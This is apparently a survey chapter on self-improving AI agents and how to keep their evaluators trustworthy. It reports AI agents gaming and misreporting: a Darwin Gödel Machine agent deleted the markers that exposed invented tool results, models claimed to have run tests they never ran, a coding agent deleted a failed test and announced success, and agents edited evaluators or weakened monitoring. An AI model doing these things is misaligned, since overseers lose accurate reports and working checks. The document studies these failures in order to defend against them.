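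In several studies, gains carried over to new settings. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits helped on a benchmark it had not evolved on, and with a newer model. Jiang and colleagues took skills their system had developed in one agent framework and used them unchanged in four others. Accuracy on test questions rose in 11 of 12 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. On spreadsheet tasks, the gains ranged from 1.1 to 35.0 points. These tests rule out memorized training answers as the main explanation, but a shortcut that exploits the grader would also transfer, because the graders stayed the same.

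The recitation study comes closest to testing whether a program serves its purpose. The best program from its second study had an error of 0.079 on held-out recordings, compared with 0.760 for the program the developers had built by hand over several months. The comparison is not entirely fair, because nobody had tuned the old program for this score and the researchers used the held-out results to choose the winner. They have since put the new program into their product, with the old one as a fallback, so its users now provide a check that the agent could not study.

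## Keeping the evaluator out of the system's reach

A system that edits its own code may also be able to change its grader, because the grading code can be among the files it is allowed to edit. Raising the score by altering the measuring process is called *evaluator tampering*. It differs from memorizing answers or looking up a known fix, which leave the grader unchanged.

Tampering does more lasting damage than an ordinary shortcut, because every later version inherits the altered check. If an edit makes the grader count every task as solved, and the gate uses that grader for both versions, every later comparison ends in a tie. The gate can then no longer detect improvements or regressions, even if no later edit tampers with the grader. An edit can also have this effect by accident, for example by tidying a log format that the grader relied on.

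### The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score

Zhang and colleagues ran into this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce false claims of tool use. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, though it had not run them.

To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. The evaluator detected an imitated tool call when these markers appeared in text that the model had written itself. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding imitations and, once it had none, up to 1 more for using real tools throughout. The score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks.

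In a run of 150 rounds, one agent legitimately scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the output. Another agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two edits. The second edit removed the markers that the evaluator used to detect invented results, although the instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the evaluator could no longer detect them.

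The problem was visible in the code but not in the score. Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents' code changes, and the archive links each agent to its ancestors and their edits. Their evidence of tampering is the edit that removed the marker lines. Without that review, the tampered agent would have been a likely parent for further edits, because the system favours high-scoring agents.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible. But the markers came from code the agent could edit, so the evaluator was only partly out of reach. An independent record, such as a log kept by the sandbox, would have helped. If the sandbox logs dozens of commands but the agent's record contains no markers, the detector is broken.

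### An audit of five systems

This was not an isolated case, according to Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, published in September. They use "harness tampering" for any edit that breaks a condition the improvement process depends on, and classify each case in two ways. The first is the job of the affected code: running a version, evaluating it, selecting versions, recording results, or passing material on to later rounds. The second is the broken condition, of which there are seven:

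- a measurement must be a valid measure of what it claims to measure;
- a record must match what happened;
- a computation or decision must follow the required procedure;
- an action must stay within its permitted limits;
- protected files must remain intact;
- each result must carry the right source and version;
- nothing required may be missing.

For example, if a stored score differs from the measured one, the fault is in recording, and it violates the condition that records must match events. The labels apply regardless of intent or whether the edit helped the agent, so honest mistakes count too.

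Real edits had no verified labels, so a test set was made by having a language model insert pairs of changes into recorded edits from three systems. In each pair, one change broke a condition and the other was harmless, but both were in the same place and had the same apparent purpose. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate at judging whether a given change was tampering, with 90.4% correct. Finding the tampering within a whole edit was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol found the most, 86.7%, but also flagged 9.3% of the harmless changes. GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% and flagged 6.3% of the harmless changes, at about 3% of Sol's cost. No model identified the affected job or the broken condition much more than 60% of the time.

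Wang and colleagues then had Luna audit the published runs of five systems. Four improve agents or workflows automatically, and the fifth, ScientistOne, does automated research without evolving its own harness.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Findings left in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
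| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These are one model's unconfirmed findings, and many could be false alarms. If a round contains ten harmless changes and Luna has a 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each one, 48% of such rounds will have at least one false alarm. The real false-alarm rate could be lower, because the harmless changes in the test set resembled tampering more than ordinary edits do. But Luna also missed a quarter of the planted cases.

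The findings also do not measure how often a score was inflated. In HyperAgents, 59% of them concern evaluation, but the system's main evaluator is fixed, so many of these may involve checks that an agent runs on its own work. The evidence on inheritance is more useful. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, selecting for high scores did not remove some findings from the first ten rounds, which were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds.

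### What agents report about their own work

A gate that relies on the agent's own report of whether its edit worked has no independent evaluator. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026), at the research organisation Transluce, measured how far such reports can be trusted in 8,600 real coding sessions, using a language model to judge each session against a detailed rubric. One category was overselling success, which includes declaring unfinished work done and concealing errors. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set.

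Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. "Severe" means blatant or with serious consequences, so these rates exclude milder exaggeration. Severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission occurred in 1.9% of the public sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's.

Such rates are low for a single session but matter in a long unattended run. If each of 100 rounds had an independent 1.8% chance of a severely false report, the chance of at least one would be 84%, or about 10% at Transluce's own rate. Ordinary coding sessions may differ from rounds of self-editing, and the gap between the two collections shows how much the rate depends on the setting.

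### The protected verification layer

The remedy is to put everything that determines a commit where no candidate can change it. Wu and colleagues, whose Statistical Gödel Machines limit the chance of any false commit in a whole run, call this the *protected verification layer*. It has four parts, and their theorem needs each of them:

| Protected part | What the theorem assumes | What happens if the system can edit it |
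|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The score measures the same quality throughout | A higher score may reflect a different measure |
| Held-out data and access to it | Test results are fresh evidence about the finished candidate | A candidate can contain the answers |
| Decision rule | The error level is set before the results are known | The system can loosen the rule after seeing them |
| Record of past tests | The error levels of all tests add up to no more than the budget | Forgotten tests free up budget that is already spent |

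A candidate that controls its own grade breaks the guarantee, because it is certain to pass test $k$ no matter how low the gate sets the level $\alpha_k$.

A candidate that can alter its own results can pass even if the test demands stronger evidence. Suppose the incumbent solves 60% of tasks and a worthless candidate makes all its own results count as successes. It then shows no breaks, and about 40% of tasks look like fixes. Under the strict spending rule for a run of unknown length, the hundredth test requires 31 straight fixes, which the candidate reaches after about 78 tasks.

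Damage to the record is less obvious because each test still looks valid. The same rule gives the first test a significance level of 0.025 and later tests much less. If an edit or a restart resets the count before every test, each one runs at 0.025. Over 30 independent tests of worthless candidates, the chance of a false commit can reach 53%, above the guaranteed limit of 5%. Wu and colleagues therefore require that, before the system receives any results, it permanently record how much of that 5% each test uses.

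The layer also has to make sure that the version it installs is the version it tested. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the code changes, is enough for this. The layer must also include any logs or sensors the evaluator depends on, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers show.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested what happens when only part of the layer is protected. Agents edited machine-learning programs that judged credit risk, classified images or recognized the sentiment of a text. Scripted attacks tried both to change the evaluator and to reach the held-out data.

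| Protection | Attacks on the evaluator | Attacks on the held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| None | all succeeded | all succeeded |
| Evaluator only | none succeeded | all succeeded |
| Held-out data only | all succeeded | none succeeded |
| Both | none succeeded | none succeeded |

Unscripted agents, prompted only to improve their score, edited the evaluator in half the episodes and never touched the held-out data. Scoring with a clean copy outside the agent's workspace stopped tampering from succeeding, but raised the median running time by 25% to 31%. The 50% rate is a poor guide to other agents because both models were small and open, and both produced exactly this rate across two kinds of agent, so one kind may have edited the evaluator every time and the other never. The result for partial protection depends much less on the model, because protecting one route fails if the other is left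 open.

A protected layer guarantees only that the declared test runs. Candidates can still win through shortcuts that the evaluator rewards, and a bug in the layer remains until people fix it.

### Evaluators that improve along with the system

One argument against keeping the evaluator fixed is that it eventually becomes too easy to satisfy as the system improves. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports this in agents that write scientific papers. When the same model-based reviewer judged every paper throughout the search, the writer ended with all 75 of its validation papers accepted, although half the papers in the human data behind the experiment were rejected. Once every paper passes, the reviewer's verdicts no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one. Many kinds of work, including papers and mathematical proofs, also have no automatic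 test, so some learned judge is unavoidable.

Their system, first released in June 2026, is named after a hypothesis in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do. It evolves the evaluators together with the agents they judge, under strict rules about when an evaluator may change.

#### Epochs and the anchor

The search runs in *epochs*. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents' work, so scores within the epoch are comparable. Meanwhile the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on a *ground-truth anchor*, a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels. For paper reviewers, these are real decisions to accept or reject. For graders of proofs, they are marks that people gave to solutions of Olympiad problems. (Unlike a fixed anchor, it is not an old version of the agent.)

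At the end of an epoch, the evaluator with the best anchor result takes over, and a tie goes to the current one. The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, the 5th percentile of its plausible range. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples gets about 0.53, while one that is right on 75 of 100 gets about 0.67. The second wins despite its lower raw score because it was tested on more examples.

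When the system replaces its evaluator, it erases every score that depended on the old one. Otherwise an agent could keep its lead because a more lenient evaluator had scored its work. To limit the total amount of regrading, the system regrades old work only when the search returns to it, and it doubles the interval between possible evaluator replacements each time.

Even here, the agents can edit the evaluators, their own prompts and the procedure that writes edits, but not the anchor, the replacement rule or the code that runs the scoring. Wu and colleagues similarly allow changes to an evaluator, but they require a separate argument that the new evaluator is valid, because passing a test under the old one does not justify the change. In this system, the anchor supplies that argument.

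#### Results

The comparison system searches in the same way but keeps its evaluators fixed:

| Work | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 75.0% | 82.1% | tests on 28 held-out tasks |
| Polyglot (coding) | 69.9% | 71.7% | tests on 166 held-out tasks |
| Papers accepted, similar search cost | 21.8% | 38.8% | four model reviewers |
| Proofs, average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | three model graders |

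The coding results have the most reliable judge, but the differences are small. On DeepSWE the difference is two tasks (23 against 21), and even if it came from two fixes and no breaks, the exact test would give a p-value of 0.25. On Polyglot the difference is three tasks, with a p-value of at least 0.125.

It is also doubtful that better reviewing produced the DeepSWE gain. The search used eight code reviewers over time, including the original, and Iacob and colleagues checked their verdicts against the actual test results. All the replacement reviewers except the last accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed their tests. The last accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it also accepted only 35% of correct ones. The best coder had appeared before that last reviewer, while the reviewers were still accepting nearly everything. Sharing code between coder and reviewer may have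 helped more than the verdicts did.

The gain in accepted papers is large even when the system's own reviewer is left out of the panel (42% against 26%). But no person read the papers, and a system can learn to write papers that model reviewers in general tend to accept. The difference in proof marks is within the noise, since each average has a standard error of about 0.4.

Comparing the evaluators with human labels is a more direct check, and the results are mixed. In a separate experiment, the evolved proof grader agreed with human marks on 67.3% of 548 proofs, compared with 65.7% for the grader from a search whose evaluator stayed fixed, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The most accurate paper reviewer came from the fixed-evaluator search and agreed with 88% of the human decisions, compared with 84% for the best evolved reviewer.

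Iacob and colleagues gave up some of that accuracy to correct a bias. The reviewer with 88% accuracy accepted papers by AI writers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as papers by people. They collected the AI papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepts papers by AI writers and by people at similar rates, and agrees with 80% of the human decisions. But the reward treats every collected paper as bad, including any that deserved acceptance. Equal acceptance rates are also right only if the two groups of papers are equally good.

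Fixed judges saturate, and replacing them keeps the search from stalling, but it is not yet clear that this makes the final work much better by standards outside the system.

### What checks the anchor

An evolving evaluator can be no more trustworthy than the labels used to decide whether to replace it, because even a good anchor cannot reward judgement that is better than its labels. If 10% of an anchor's labels are wrong, an evaluator with perfect judgement scores 90%, and one that reproduces the labellers' mistakes scores 100% and replaces it. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak, noisy or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that their own anchors of conference decisions and Olympiad marks are imperfect.

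The system compares new evaluators on the same examples in every epoch, so the anchor has the same problems as any reused held-out set. If each estimate can be off by 3 points, a replacement can be up to 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaces. The anchor can also become outdated, because labels for last year's papers or programs may not cover the faults in next year's.

If a second anchor is added to check the first, the second needs checking too, so the checking must eventually rest on something the loop does not produce, such as experts who relabel a sample or evidence from people who use the results. OpenAI used this kind of audit to discover that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken, which shows that even anchors made of executable tests need auditing. People should repair an anchor outside the loop, then rescore the current evaluator and its rivals on the corrected version.

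### The limits of proof

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, published in October, that no gate can be both sound and complete for all possible programs, however good its evaluator. A *sound* gate accepts only real improvements, and a *complete* gate accepts every real improvement. They treat agents as programs and require the gate to be an algorithm that always finishes with an answer.

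The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Let the incumbent be a program that outputs 0, and let the candidate be a program that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the gate expects:

- If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0. It is no better than the incumbent, so the gate is not sound.
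- If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1. It is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The argument also works for any other score that depends only on what a program does, provided one achievable behaviour scores higher than another.

Several ways around the theorem fail. A gate that only has to find one improvement among the proposals, rather than judge each one, faces the same obstacle, even if it can read the proposer's code. A gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time also faces it, because a deterministic program could work through all the possible random choices and take the majority answer. Hiding the gate makes the troublesome candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict a hidden gate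 from its past decisions.

#### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete, for every program and with no limit on running time. It does not show that self-improvement is impossible or that any existing gate is faulty. Soundness alone is achievable, since a gate that rejects everything is sound. Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel Machine is a useful sound gate, though it misses infinitely many real improvements. Statistical Gödel Machines are also consistent with the theorem, since they are not guaranteed to find any improvement. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults people, because such a gate is not an algorithm, but people are not guaranteed to judge correctly.

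A perfect gate is possible in a narrower sense if each candidate may run for at most $T$ steps and there are finitely many candidates. The gate can run them all, so it will find an improvement in the time-limited score whenever one exists. The self-defeating candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than $T$ steps. Practical systems already have time limits and finitely many candidates, so the impossibility theorem matters less to them than the gap between the time-limited score and real quality.

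#### Drift under a perfect gate

Moser and colleagues show that this gap can grow with every commit. Take ten tasks and an agent that solves all of them, but too slowly for the time limit. Each edit makes one task fast and breaks another:

| Commits | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
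| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The measured score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5, even though the gate makes no error in any round, nobody tampers with it, and there is no measurement noise. Keeping the original version for comparison would not help, because under the same time limit the final version beats it by five tasks to none.

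A longer time limit reveals the loss immediately. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-evaluating with a much longer one. This catches losses that show up under a longer limit, but not losses in a quality that the evaluator never measures. They do not determine how fast the true score can fall between the longer checks if the proposer adapts to the schedule.
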